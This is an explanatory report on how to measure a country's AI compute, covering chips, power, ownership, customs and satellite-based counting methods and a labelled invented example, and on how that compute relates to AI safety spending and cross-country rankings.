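# The growth of national AI compute and its effect on investment in AI safety

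## What national AI compute and AI safety investment are

National AI compute is a country's capacity to train and run artificial intelligence systems. It consists of specialised chips and the electric power and networks that keep them working. AI safety investment is the money, staff and computing time that governments, companies and private funders spend on reducing the chance that AI systems cause serious harm. A country whose AI compute doubles faces the question of whether its safety spending should change, and if so by how much.

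Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. The estimate excludes capacity already in place. A small country, though, can double its total capacity with one data centre.

### Chips, operations and power

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI. While an ordinary processor handles many kinds of task, an accelerator is designed to do a huge number of multiplications and additions at once, which is most of what an AI model needs. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium) and Huawei (Ascend) also design their own. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million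 accelerators by late 2025.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication, and the size of a computing job, such as training one model, is measured in total FLOP. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or data centre. A chip that sustains a thousand trillion FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Even official documents mix up the two units. *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), a planning guide from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), states the compute needed to train a model in operations per second, although it should be a total.

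Chips differ in speed, so the usual unit for adding them up is the H100-equivalent, the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed, not memory or the links between chips.

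Data centres are also measured in watts. One accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. A site's IT power is the total drawn by its accelerators, the rest of its servers, its switches and its management computers. Its facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI estimates that 96 AI data centres have a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts and a combined facility power of 19.6 gigawatts. The gap at a single site ranges from 20 to 50%, so an announcement of a "one gigawatt" data centre is ambiguous unless it specifies IT or facility power.

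Measuring compute by power use can understate its growth, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. OpenAI used about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a more than ninefold increase. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity in H100-equivalents grew about 17-fold over the same two years.

A cluster is a set of accelerators connected by fast networks so that they can work on one job. National totals add up chips from many clusters, so they can overstate the largest job a country can run. The OECD warns that ten supercomputers are not equivalent to one large machine with the same combined speed, because a job could not run across all ten. A country with 50,000 accelerators spread over twenty universities may teach many students but still be unable to train a very large model.

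AI chips can be used for training, which sets a model's internal numbers (its weights) from data, or for inference, which runs the trained model on new inputs. A training run takes far more computing than a single answer, but a popular model gives so many answers that inference usually takes more computing over the model's life. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that the split between research and development and inference at OpenAI in 2025 was roughly even. A country can therefore host a lot of AI compute without training any notable models, because its chips are serving customers. Training and inference also call for different safety work, since training produces new abilities that someone has to test, while inference spreads existing ones and creates more opportunities for misuse and malfunction.

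### Whose compute it is

Hosted compute is located in the country. Owned compute belongs to the country's firms or its state, wherever the machines are. Accessible compute is whatever the country's users can get time on. If a US cloud company builds a data centre in Chile and rents all of it to a developer in Germany, Chile hosts the compute, the US owns it, and Germany has access to it, but Chilean universities cannot use it.

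Foreign companies often operate a country's data centres. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected 775 data centre projects, built or planned, in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their investment value, and 56% of the value among projects with a reported AI use. These figures are rough because investment value stands in for computing capacity and data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. The team also found no operator for 36% of the value, so the American share may well be higher. An operator may not own the chips, but its home government can still make legal claims on it. Richardson and colleagues therefore conclude that building data centres at home does not guarantee sovereignty over them. A data centre's location also doesn't determine who uses it. *Trends in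 AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of where the largest AI machines are located, notes that customers reach many of them remotely through the cloud.

Most of this compute is privately owned. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Companies own much of what ministers call national compute, so any safety spending that goes with it comes largely from company budgets. The state can require or encourage that spending but does not decide it line by line.

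Public compute is the part of national AI compute that a government owns, funds or subsidises for chosen users, so the government can direct its use. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that a government with plenty of public compute can directly support independent testing of AI systems. They also caution that a high supercomputer ranking does not show that a machine suits model training or that outside researchers can use it.

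### Why states want compute

Governments invest in national AI compute partly to support research. Companies now train most of the largest models, and universities without comparable machines cannot build such systems or study them at full scale. Governments also invest to support industry, for which the OECD distinguishes two policies that need different machines. Countries "scale up" by building a few large systems when they want breakthroughs in fields such as medicine or language technology. To spread AI to ordinary firms and classrooms, they "scale out" with many small systems, as Thailand and Indonesia have done by placing clusters in universities.

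Defence and independence are harder to separate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that foreign compute may be open to espionage and sabotage, and that its supplier can raise the price or yield to political pressure. A defence ministry therefore has good reason not to run secret work on it. The paper also notes that "sovereign" capability can mean either compute located in the country or compute that is also domestically owned. Neither meaning requires the chips to be made domestically. TSMC makes nearly all leading accelerators, mostly in Taiwan, so a state that builds and owns its data centres still depends on a foreign supplier for the chips.

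The OECD wrote its blueprint because governments were making AI plans without knowing whether they had the machines to carry them out. It found in 2023 that no country had adequate data on its AI compute or a targeted plan for it. In a survey behind the document, with 118 complete responses, only 27% of respondents said that they measured their AI compute capacity, and another 22% used some metrics irregularly. The blueprint starts from how much compute a country has, how much it needs and how it compares with others, and it sorts the planning into three dimensions:

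- Capacity covers supply and demand, now and in future. How much of the country's general computing equipment can run AI? Does a server abroad that domestic users reach through the cloud count as national?
- Effectiveness is about whether anyone can make good use of the machines. It takes in skilled staff, law and regulation, research, and the cost and terms of access.
- Resilience covers security, sovereignty and sustainability, which in practice means cyberattacks, location and ownership, supply chains, electricity and water.

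None of the blueprint's headings covers harm from the AI systems themselves. Security in the blueprint means protecting the infrastructure and its supply, and the planning question closest to safety is whether training courses promote the principles of trustworthy AI. A government could follow the blueprint faithfully and produce a complete compute plan with no safety budget. Some later definitions are broader. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes sovereign AI as including autonomy over safety controls, alongside data, compute and the adaptation of models. Under that definition, the ability to test and restrain a system is part of the independence a state is paying for.

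### What counts as safety investment

Government spending on AI safety goes mainly to institutes and grants. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Research grants pay universities and non-profit groups to study questions such as how a model arrives at its answers and how to keep control of a system that does not behave as intended.

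Developers also do their own safety work, mostly out of public view. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, hire people to attack models before release, and build systems to monitor models already in use.

Accounts of AI safety investment should list computing time separately. Accelerators are scarce enough that the heads of most large AI companies have said publicly that they want more than they can buy, and a safety team with a generous grant but no access to accelerators cannot do much with large models. A thousand free hours on a public cluster for an outside testing group is safety investment, but it should be counted only once. If the ministry records the cluster's cost and the testing group records the same hours as income in kind, the country appears to have spent twice.

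Borderline cases require judgement. A workable rule is to count spending as AI safety investment if it reduces the chance of serious harm from an AI system, regardless of which department pays for it.

| Activity | Safety investment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding a model's weights against theft | Yes | A thief can run the model without its safeguards |
| Ordinary protection of office networks | No | The organisation would need it without AI |
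| Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Yes | The harm would come from the AI system |
| Filters that stop a model from helping to build weapons | Yes | Same reason |
| Removing spam or illegal posts from a social network | Mostly no | The harm usually comes from people's posts |
| Training a model to follow instructions reliably | In part | It also makes a better product |

Only some spending on cybersecurity and content moderation therefore counts as AI safety investment, but both fields are so large that a government that counts all of it will dwarf everything else in its total. An institute's budget can also mix safety with other work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, produced one of the assessments that Prabhakar and colleagues cite for the gap between American and Chinese models, which they put at three to eight months in mid-2026. Such a comparison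 informs trade and defence policy at least as much as it prevents harm. Published safety totals are more useful if they list the doubtful items separately, so that readers can exclude them.

### Two opposed expectations

Safety investment can be stated as an amount or as a safety share, a fraction of some stated total such as a developer's compute. When total compute grows fast, a fixed amount soon becomes a much smaller share. If OpenAI had given a safety team a fixed 10,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, the team would have had about a tenth of the company's compute at the time and about 0.6% two years later, based on Epoch AI's estimates. To keep its share, the team would have needed around 170,000 H100-equivalents by then.

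One expectation is that growth in compute intensifies the race between AI developers and reduces safety work. Safety work takes engineers, chips and time that could have gone into performance. With more compute, a developer and its rivals can all improve performance more in the same time, so a developer that delays for safety work falls further behind. A developer that expects its competitor to skip a month of testing has a reason to skip it too, even if both would prefer that they both test. The problem worsens if greater performance makes a given level of safety harder to reach (the safety-performance trade-off), because the same safety budget then provides less protection with each new model.

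The opposite expectation is that more compute makes safety work both easier to do and more valuable. Testing a model means running it, often many thousands of times, so safety research benefits when more compute is available. A developer or country with a comfortable lead can also take time for safety checks, even if that narrows its lead. And a system that does more, for more people, can do more damage when it fails, which justifies spending more to prevent failures.

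Both sides can be partly right. If compute triples while safety spending doubles, the amount spent on safety has risen but its share has fallen. Whether people are safer depends on how fast the need for safety work grows. A falling share may do no harm if testing a large model costs little more than testing a small one, but even a constant share could be too small if every jump in compute brings new abilities that need their own tests and safeguards.

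Whether safety spending rises with compute also depends on who decides. A single planner who would bear all the harm has good reason to raise safety spending along with compute. Competitors have less reason to do so when each keeps the gains of being first and the harm falls on everybody. Both sides of the debate rely mostly on formal models of such races, built by economists and other theorists, because data on what developers and governments spend on safety are scarce.

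## How to count the AI compute in one country

Judging whether a country's safety spending is keeping up with its compute requires a figure for the compute. Companies publish little about their chips, so every national figure is an estimate from indirect evidence such as sales, customs records, electricity supply and satellite photographs. Estimates for the same country can differ by a factor of two or more, often because they count different things.

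The work goes in this order:

1. Fix the date, the boundary (hosted, owned or accessible compute) and the types of chip that count.
2. Choose a counting method that suits the boundary, and a second one to check it if the data exist.
3. Convert the result to one unit, usually H100-equivalents, and state the number format.
4. Subtract chips that are idle, unpowered or worn out if the question is about working compute.
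5. State a range.

### Date, boundary and chip types

A stock of chips that doubles every nine months grows by almost 60% in six months, so accurate counts from January and July can seem to contradict each other. The date of a count also has to refer to one event, either the sale of the chips or their installation. A chip enters the sales figures when its maker books the revenue, but it can't be used until someone installs it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database assumes a lag of one quarter between sale and deployment.

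The method depends largely on whether the count covers hosted, owned or accessible compute. Customs records and site surveys suit hosted compute because they show where chips are, while ownership records show who owns them. Accessible compute is the hardest to count because the contracts under which AI developers rent data centres are often secret.

The choice of which chips to count matters more for a small country than for a large one. Epoch AI's sales figures leave out gaming GPUs, although some AI developers use them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and three co-authors, includes only machines that had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer when they started up. The leader in March 2025 had 200,000 chips, so a new cluster of 1,500 similar chips would have been too small to include. In a small country, that rule could exclude most of the machines.

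| Method | Suits | Usual error as a count of hosted compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and ownership records | Owned compute | Too high for the owners' home country, too low for host countries |
| Customs and production data | Hosted compute | Too high for transit countries, too low where chips arrive by smuggling |
| Site-by-site counts | Hosted compute | Too low, especially where sites are small |
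| GPU cluster database | Large single machines | Much too low |
| Cloud regions | Accessible compute | Gives no quantity of chips |
| Top500 list | Scientific supercomputers | Much too low for AI |
| Governments' GPU totals | Public compute | Too low |

### Sales and ownership records

Sales estimates start from a chip maker's revenue, which Nvidia reports every quarter for its AI computing products. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales database splits that revenue among chip models, using what the company tells investors about each, and divides each part by an estimated average price. If Nvidia earned $30 billion in a quarter and 80% came from a model selling at $30,000, it shipped 800,000 of those chips.

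The chip price is the least reliable part of the estimate. H100 prices in press and analyst reports range from $20,000 to $40,000, depending on the year, the buyer and whether the price included part of a server. Some of the revenue also comes from software and other equipment.

The one good outside check on the result comes from Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is only about 2% too low, but it counts too many Hopper chips and about 15% too few Blackwell chips. The error is larger than 2% in H100-equivalents because a Blackwell chip is much faster. Other makers disclose less, so Epoch AI infers Google's purchases of TPUs from the revenue of Broadcom,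 which supplies them, and takes its Huawei figures from outside analysts.

Figures on AI chips are mostly worldwide totals and rarely show where the chips went. China is a partial exception. To comply with American export controls, Nvidia made slower chips for Chinese buyers, and sales of those chips give a direct but incomplete count of legal Chinese purchases.

Ownership records divide the world's AI chip sales among buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes a database that covers the largest American cloud companies, the developer xAI, and Chinese customers as a group. It has almost no data on countries such as Brazil or Poland. It also assigns chips that an American company runs in Ireland or Malaysia to that company, so using it to estimate how much compute each country hosts would overstate the American total and understate the totals for the host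 countries. The database does not show who uses the chips, and Epoch AI points out that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models.

### Customs and production data

A country that makes no accelerators has to import them, so its customs records should include every one. The basic method is to divide the value of imported AI hardware by the price per chip, then add domestic production and subtract exports. Epoch AI's chip imports database, updated in November 2026, combines worldwide customs records with production data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that its estimate for China includes domestically made chips.

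Customs codes are too broad for counting AI compute. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* explains that Nvidia classifies AI servers under code 8471.50 and separate accelerators under 8473.30. The codes alone do not distinguish an AI server from a cheap laptop, so counting everything under them gives too high a total. An analyst can try to pick out the AI hardware, for example by its price per unit, but has to guess where to set the cutoff.

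Searching trade records for "chips" would miss most of the relevant imports, because an accelerator already mounted in a server crosses the border as part of a computer. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the United States should be importing about 15% of the world's production of chips of all kinds. Yet American records show only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, or 3% of world chip imports. The paper also warns of double counting, because United Nations data treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories and record a chip that passes from one to the other as a further export.

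Chips that pass through a country are a more serious problem. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. It considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. An analyst who used only Malaysia's records would conclude those chips had stayed in Malaysia. Checking each country's exports against its partners' imports is therefore worthwhile, although it misses goods that neither country recorded.

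The number of chips that neither side recorded can only be estimated from other evidence. Epoch AI made two such estimates for China. The first starts from allegations that chips left the legal supply chain and corrects for false reports and missed cases. The second starts from the number of dealers selling smuggled chips inside China and how much they sell. Smugglers have to both divert and resell each chip, so the two estimates should agree, and they overlap substantially. The range is still wide: 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000.

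Counts of known cases are much lower. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, counted only chips named explicitly in six months of government records, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Its report also shows why an import record doesn't establish who ultimately owns the hardware. Megaspeed International, which news reports call the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, brought in $4.6 billion of it from 2022 to 2025, and C4ADS says the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

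### Site-by-site counts

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because their cooling equipment on the roof or along the walls, rows of backup generators and electrical substation are all visible from above. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then looks for permits. Air quality permits are especially useful because diesel generators pollute, so the owner has to declare how many there are and how powerful they are.

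Epoch AI estimates a site's power mainly from its cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the equipment has to be large enough to remove it. Epoch AI compared hundreds of cooling products to learn how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and its fans. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

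where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the building listed a water flow that implies almost exactly the same figure.

The method is not always so accurate. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one type of cooling unit for another, and their early estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Comparing several sources for one site helps to catch such errors. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

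Missing sites usually distort a national total more than errors at known sites do. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the coverage at 44%, across 86 sites, in September. Most of the sites are in the United States, and the database leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024. Sites under 100 megawatts are often missed, and some Amazon buildings have no cooling equipment visible from above. The count for a site can also be too high, because a finished building with its cooling in place may not have its chips yet.

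As a last resort, a national total can be corrected by dividing it by the database's worldwide coverage of 30 to 79%. If the database lists 100,000 H100-equivalents in a country, this gives an estimated total between about 127,000 and 333,000. The correction is unreliable because that coverage is an average over all countries, and the database may include every large site in one country and none in its neighbour.

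When only a project's budget is known, Epoch AI's cost model gives a very rough estimate of its IT power. In this model, the full cost is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. A $1.9 billion data centre would have about 50 megawatts of IT power, if the announced sum covers the chips.

### Lists of clusters, supercomputers and cloud regions

The GPU cluster database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counts machines that somebody has written about. Automated web searches in 12-day windows from 2019 to 2025 returned more than 20,000 websites and about 2,500 possible machines. A language model extracted names and chip counts from the pages, and people then checked the entries. Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong. The published study covers about 500 machines from that period.

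The team estimates that it found 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and suggests that each country's true total is probably five to ten times its listed one. That multiplier may not fit every country, because coverage is uneven. The database includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and it probably covers government machines much better than private ones. If universities own most of a country's clusters, the listed total may already be nearly complete, and multiplying it by five would greatly overstate the country's capacity.

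Low coverage also makes trends unreliable. China's share of the listed compute roughly doubled between 2019 and early 2022 and then fell by more than half, but the study does not establish whether these changes were real or caused by missing data. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses the Chinese figures only as a lower bound. The database is still one of the best public sources on large individual machines, since it includes about half of the machines used for the 25 largest known training runs. However, it was last updated in March 2026.

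The Top500 list, which is older and narrower, has ranked supercomputers since 1993 by how fast they solve a standard set of linear equations. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) uses the machines' listed peak speeds as a proxy for national compute in 56 countries over more than 30 years, and no other source goes back so far. The list is a reasonable proxy for scientific computing but a poor one for AI, because entry is voluntary and cloud companies have little reason to interrupt paying work to run the test. Chinese owners also stopped submitting machines in 2022.

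The Top500 test also uses 64-bit numbers, while AI work mostly uses 16-bit or shorter ones. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar scores on the test, at 5.6 × 10^17 and 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At the 8-bit arithmetic used in AI, Eagle is nearly seven times as fast as Fugaku, because Eagle contains GPUs and Fugaku does not.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues (2025), in work for the OECD, count cloud regions instead. A cloud region is a group of data centres that a company such as Amazon or Google rents out under one place name, and the companies publish which accelerators customers can rent in each. The count shows whether customers can rent AI compute inside the country, which is useful where laws require data to stay there. It does not show how much compute the country has, since a region with 500 accelerators counts the same as one with 100,000. It also leaves out state supercomputers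 and machines that companies keep for their own use.

### Governments' own GPU totals

A ministry can count the chips that it bought or subsidised, but it usually can't count those in private data centres. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, governments increasingly lack data on their own national infrastructure. An official total may therefore be far too low for the country, even if it counts public compute exactly. The study suggests requiring companies to report their largest machines and their total capacity, which would provide much of the missing data.

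Official totals can also mix chips in use with chips on order, or include rented chips that a cloud company also counts. Even the word "GPU" is ambiguous. Huang gave the Blackwell total as 6 million because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. Epoch AI has seen industry sources write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" when they meant 50,000 GPUs. A GB200 NVL72 is a server with 72 GPUs, so the phrase taken literally would mean 3.6 million GPUs. A usable official total includes the chip model, the number installed and the date.

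### Converting to one unit

For a whole country, the sum runs over every type of chip:

H100-equivalents = Σ (number of chips of a type × speed of that type ÷ speed of an H100)

Both speeds must be for the same number format. A chip can calculate with numbers of 32, 16, 8 or sometimes 4 bits, and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to multiply. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed because, as far as it knows, most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers. An H100 does 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed because it includes the gain from sparsity, a technique that skips multiplications by zero. Most AI work does not use sparsity. Using a speed with sparsity for a new chip and the speed without it for the H100 would count the country's new chips at twice their actual compute.

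The number format can change a comparison a great deal. Suppose an older chip has half the 16-bit speed of an H100 and no 8-bit mode. It counts as half an H100 at 16 bits but only a quarter at 8 bits, because the H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers and the older chip doesn't. In the GPU cluster database, the American lead over China is about 5 to 1 in 16-bit speed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives the lead as almost 9 to 1 in H100-equivalents, though its rounded totals, 850,000 and 110,000, give a ratio of just under 8.

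When the starting point is electric power, one more formula comes first:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ power per installed chip

The power per installed chip is the chip's rated power plus its share of the power used by the processors, memory and network around it. Epoch AI multiplies the rated power by 1.74 for many servers, based on a recent Nvidia model, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses 2.03, based on an older one. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power would hold about 57,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts by the first figure and 49,000 by the second. If only the facility power is available, dividing it by the site's overhead ratio gives the IT power. Epoch AI's default ratio is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

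The answer then depends heavily on the chip model, as Epoch AI's figures for five large American sites show. The last column is compute divided by power.

| Site | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
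| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

Amazon owns New Carlisle and installs its own Trainium chips, which probably explains the site's low figure. A rule of 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt would overstate the site's compute by half. When Epoch AI does not know which chips a site contains, it assumes they are the ones the owner was buying about three months earlier.

### Idle, old and slow chips

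All these conversions use peak speed, which a chip reaches only if every one of its arithmetic units is always busy. In practice, chips wait for data from memory and for results from other chips, and a large job may have to restart when one machine fails. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumes that training runs achieve 40% of peak speed on average. At that rate, ten thousand H100s running for 90 days would perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, compared with 1.5 × 10^26 at peak. The 40% figure should be used to calculate what a country can train, but not to compare its compute with another country's published total, because nearly all published national totals are peak figures.

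Peak speed is also a poor measure of inference capacity, which often depends more on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A country's capacity to run AI agents may therefore be growing faster than its total of H100-equivalents.

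Electricity figures need a similar correction. AI data centres typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, so treating average draw as capacity undercounts the chips. If a grid operator reports that a site drew an average of 70 megawatts over a year, its capacity is probably between 88 and 117 megawatts.

Sales and import figures add up every chip since some starting year, so old chips have to be subtracted. Epoch AI thinks an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. The choice of lifespan matters little for the world total, because if the compute added each year had always been 2.5 times the previous year's, chips more than three years old would make up only about 6% of everything ever installed. It matters much more for a country that built one big machine in 2020 and little since. Chips in storage or in a data hall without power should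 also be subtracted from a count of what the country can run today, but not from a count of what it possesses.

### Stating a range

Readers can't tell from a single figure for a country's compute how weak the evidence may be. Epoch AI usually gives a 90% range, which it thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. For one of its databases on the chip supply chain, it runs the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible inputs, reports the 5th and 95th percentiles, and then compares the results with those of outside analysts.

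A spreadsheet can do the same for one country, but it only covers the uncertainties someone entered, so it will miss a data centre that nobody found. A second method is a better check if the two don't share evidence. Epoch AI's ownership figures for xAI, for example, come from its own study of xAI's data centres, so agreement between the two would not confirm either.

### An invented example

Veldia is an invented country that makes no chips. Its government wants to know how much AI compute the country hosted at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents at 8-bit speed.

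The first estimate uses imports. From 2023 to 2025, Veldia recorded $3.6 billion of imports under the customs code for servers. Its analysts judge from the prices that 20% of this was ordinary equipment, which leaves $2.88 billion of AI servers. Veldia spent $1.68 billion of that on H100 servers at $35,000 per chip, which gives 48,000 chips. It spent the other $1.2 billion on servers with a newer chip, 2.5 times as fast, at $50,000 per chip, which gives 24,000 chips. The total is 48,000 × 1 + 24,000 × 2.5 = 108,000 H100-equivalents. The analysts subtract nothing for age because none of the chips is more than three years old.

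The second estimate is based on electrical power. Satellite images show three AI data centres with a total of 60 cooling units, and each unit can remove 1.6 megawatts of heat. With a cooling overhead of 1.25, the sites' IT power is 60 × 1.6 ÷ 1.25 = 76.8 megawatts. Once installed, an H100 takes about 1.4 kilowatts and a newer chip 2 kilowatts. If the sites have the same two-to-one mix as the imports, the average is 1.6 kilowatts per chip, so they hold 48,000 chips, of which 32,000 are H100s and 16,000 are newer. That makes 72,000 H100-equivalents, a third less than the import figure.

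The analysts then look for the other 24,000 chips. A neighbouring country's customs office recorded H100s arriving from Veldia that Veldia had not recorded as exports. Some newer chips are in a warehouse because construction of their building is behind schedule. Others are installed in racks, in a hall with no grid connection or cooling units. The rest are in use in universities and company server rooms too small for the satellite survey to find.

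| Where the chips are | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Re-exported | 10,000 H100s | 10,000 |
| Stockpiled | 5,000 newer chips | 12,500 |
| Installed but unpowered | 3,000 newer chips | 7,500 |
| Running at small sites | 6,000 H100s | 6,000 |
| Total | 24,000 | 36,000 |

Veldia therefore has about 78,000 H100-equivalents running, which is the satellite figure plus the compute at the small sites. Another 20,000 are in the country but not running. Real records would never match this neatly, and some of the gap would remain unexplained.

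To get a range, the analysts divide and multiply the satellite estimate by Epoch AI's factor of 1.4, then add the small sites, which gives 57,000 to 107,000 H100-equivalents. This range is cautious because errors at three separate sites would partly cancel. The import records lower the top of the range to 98,000, since only that many H100-equivalents remain in the country after re-exports. This limit depends on chip prices. If Veldia's buyers had negotiated a 10% discount, the same money would have bought 120,000 H100-equivalents instead of 108,000, and the limit would rise to 110,000.

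The analysts report 78,000 H100-equivalents of working compute, with a likely range of 57,000 to 98,000. Plans for next year's safety testing in Veldia should start from 98,000 instead, because the stored and unpowered chips will probably be running by then.

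## How to compare countries, and why published rankings disagree

The United States has roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and China roughly 10%. But published figures for the American share range from 54% to 93%, and one well-known ranking implies that China has less than 1%. Most of the disagreement arises because publishers count different things, in different units and at different dates. All these figures are estimates of compute, not safety spending, but they affect that spending because a government that plans its safety work from the wrong ranking can misjudge its own compute by a large factor.

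### The best current estimate

Customs and production data are the best basis for comparing countries because they allow one method to cover every country. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, leaving about 18% for the rest of the world. Epoch AI relied on the fact that companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most of the trade starts there, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

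These are shares of all the compute delivered over about four and a half years, but they should be close to the shares of compute running now, because so much of it is new. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025.

The American share of new compute has also been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports Epoch AI's yearly figures, puts it at 60 to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The cumulative share, also 72%, is the better measure of who has the compute, while the 78% is the better measure of who is getting the new chips.

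Figures for other places are less reliable. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, assumes that Europe has about 5% of world compute, down from 6 or 7% in early 2025. For a small country, the compute that is re-exported or smuggled can easily exceed the compute that stays.

### The benchmark from May 2025

Many articles still quote an older Epoch AI estimate, from May 2025, that the United States had about three quarters of the total performance of the world's GPU clusters and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which have long had strong scientific supercomputers, had only marginal shares.

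There is little sign that China's share of AI compute declined once the estimates use the same unit, although the published figures fell from 15% to 10% in a year and a half. The older figure compares 16-bit speeds and comes from the cluster database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which misses most of the world's capacity. Measured in H100-equivalents, the United States' lead over China is about 8 to 1 in that database and about 7 to 1 in the newer import data.

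However, a published share can be useless just because it is old. If a country had 15% of the world's compute at the start of 2025 and its own stock stayed the same while the world's stock tripled, its share would have fallen to 5% by the end of the year.

### China's share in different units

Europe 2031 gives two figures for China's share of the world's AI compute, both from Epoch AI's database of chip owners. The share is about 5% when measured in H100-equivalents but 11.5% when measured in gigawatts, because Chinese hardware uses more power for the same work.

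China has 11.5% of the power and 5% of the compute, or 0.43 percentage points of compute per point of power. The rest of the world has 88.5% of the power and 95% of the compute, or 1.07 points per point. Chinese-owned chips therefore do about 40% as much arithmetic per watt as chips elsewhere.

Europe 2031 prefers gigawatts because its readers have to plan electricity grids. H100-equivalents are more useful for working out which models a country can train, and so which dangerous abilities someone will have to test for. Counting chips without regard to speed makes China look larger still. Banyan Hill reports that China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number.

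China's share is about 10% in the import data but about 5% in the ownership data, even though both measure computing speed. Smuggled chips could explain much of the gap. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which it considers roughly a third of China's total. That would make the total about 2 million. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) put the tracked world total at 21.3 million at the end of 2025, so China would have had about 9% with the smuggled chips and 6% without them. This is a rough reconstruction, and either database may include only some of the smuggled chips.

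| China's share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 18% | AI chips by number, 2022 to mid-2026 |
| 15% | 16-bit speed of known GPU clusters, May 2025 |
| 11.5% | Power capacity of AI chips, by owner |
| About 10% | Compute supplied since 2022, by location |
| About 5% | H100-equivalents, by owner |

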